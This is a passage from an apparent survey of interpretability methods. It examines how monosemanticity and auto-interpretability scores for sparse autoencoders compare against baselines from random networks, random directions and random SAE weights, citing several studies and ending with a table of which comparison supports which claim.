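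The choice of reference encoder may also explain part of the disagreement with the auto-interpretability score. For the ReLU and TopK SAEs, the ViT features had the highest monosemanticity scores and the lowest auto-interpretability scores on all three data sets. The correlation between the two scores was −0.65 for the ReLU SAEs, −0.45 for the TopK SAEs and 0.02 for the matching pursuit SAEs. If the ViT features' monosemanticity scores are high because of the reference encoder, the negative correlations are not evidence about the features themselves. One could test whether the ranking holds by measuring all the similarities with the same additional encoder and subtracting the average similarity of random pairs.

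The auto-interpretability score depends on captions of the images. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captioning loses visual information and that a low score may therefore not mean the feature is uninterpretable. They suggest using a model that processes the images directly. If the TopK SAEs still scored poorly with such a model, the captions would be a less likely explanation.

Comparing the scores feature by feature would also help. The published correlations compare averages over whole SAEs, and two scores can agree on which features within an SAE are clear while their averages differ for other reasons. Planting features with known meanings would be an even better test, because the right ranking would be known. Otherwise, human results for a large sample of features are the best available reference, and Colin and colleagues have shown that it is feasible to collect them for several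 thousand features.

### Comparisons with random networks and directions

A high score may come from the input data, the network's architecture or the scoring method rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and gave the random weights the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They also tested models before training, and models that kept only their trained word embeddings.

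For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It then received texts with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier study of one-layer models in which such scores separated trained from random networks. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random vectors instead of word embeddings, using a new vector each time a word occurred. Scores for this control were near 0.5, so the test can detect features that have no pattern.

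A random network can produce describable features because it starts from the same vector each time a word such as "bridge" occurs. An SAE can learn a feature for that word, and the description "the word bridge" then predicts well when the feature activates. The feature is legible and the description is correct, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it.

Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would reveal this difference. They calculated how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

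H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The control had the highest entropy of all, which means that high entropy is a sign of abstract features only if the features can also be described.

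Klotz and colleagues instead kept a trained image encoder and compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The monosemanticity score was much the same in all three cases. A measure of how well the SAE preserves each embedding's neighbours was even higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Without training, the match with human labels dropped clearly and the response to edited images fell almost to zero. Klotz and colleagues proposed these last two scores, so the result favours their own work, but the edited images would also reveal if one of their own scores were bad.

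Another useful comparison is with random directions, for which Golechha and colleagues found some of the same geometric results as for concept directions. This can happen because some geometric properties are common in high-dimensional spaces. For example, two random directions in 2048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02 in magnitude, so nearly perpendicular concept directions are not evidence that a network has separated the concepts.

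The coherence values for Chiaburu and colleagues' ReLU SAEs may be a case of this. They are 0.2111 for all six combinations of ViT or SigLIP with a data set, and 0.3146 for all three with DINOv2. Training on different encoders and photographs would be unlikely to produce the same four digits. Among 12,288 random directions, the largest cosine similarity between any two would be about 0.21 in 768 dimensions, the size of the ViT and SigLIP embeddings, and about 0.29 in DINOv2's 384. The low coherence of these SAEs may therefore reflect the random starting values of the dictionary.

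Doumanoglou and colleagues test whether a concept affects a classifier by shifting the network's internal vector along the concept's direction and measuring how the probability of a class changes. They count the effect only if it differs significantly from the effect of shifting along random directions.

Each comparison tests a different claim:

| What is random | What a clearly higher score supports |
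|---|---|
| The pairing of descriptions or captions with inputs | The descriptions contain information about the activations |
| The directions, in the same embeddings | The chosen directions are better than arbitrary ones |
| The SAE's weights, on a trained encoder | Training the SAE has helped |
| The encoder's weights, with a newly trained SAE | Training the encoder has helped |

The embedding's own coordinates are a useful baseline too. On the bird photographs, whether the SAE improved legibility depended on the score. Chiaburu and colleagues found that DINOv2's original coordinates had a higher monosemanticity score than the SAE's features (0.060 compared with 0.050) but a lower auto-interpretability score (0.28 compared with 0.35).

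A score is evidence that an encoder has learned readable structure only if it is clearly higher than the score of the same encoder with random weights. The comparison is fair only if both versions get the same inputs and the same rule for selecting features, and each gets its own newly trained SAE of the same size, because searching a larger dictionary or keeping only the best features also raises the score of random networks. Several random versions are needed to show how much the baseline varies. For text, the score should also beat that of a list of features that each respond to one word, since a random network can supply those.
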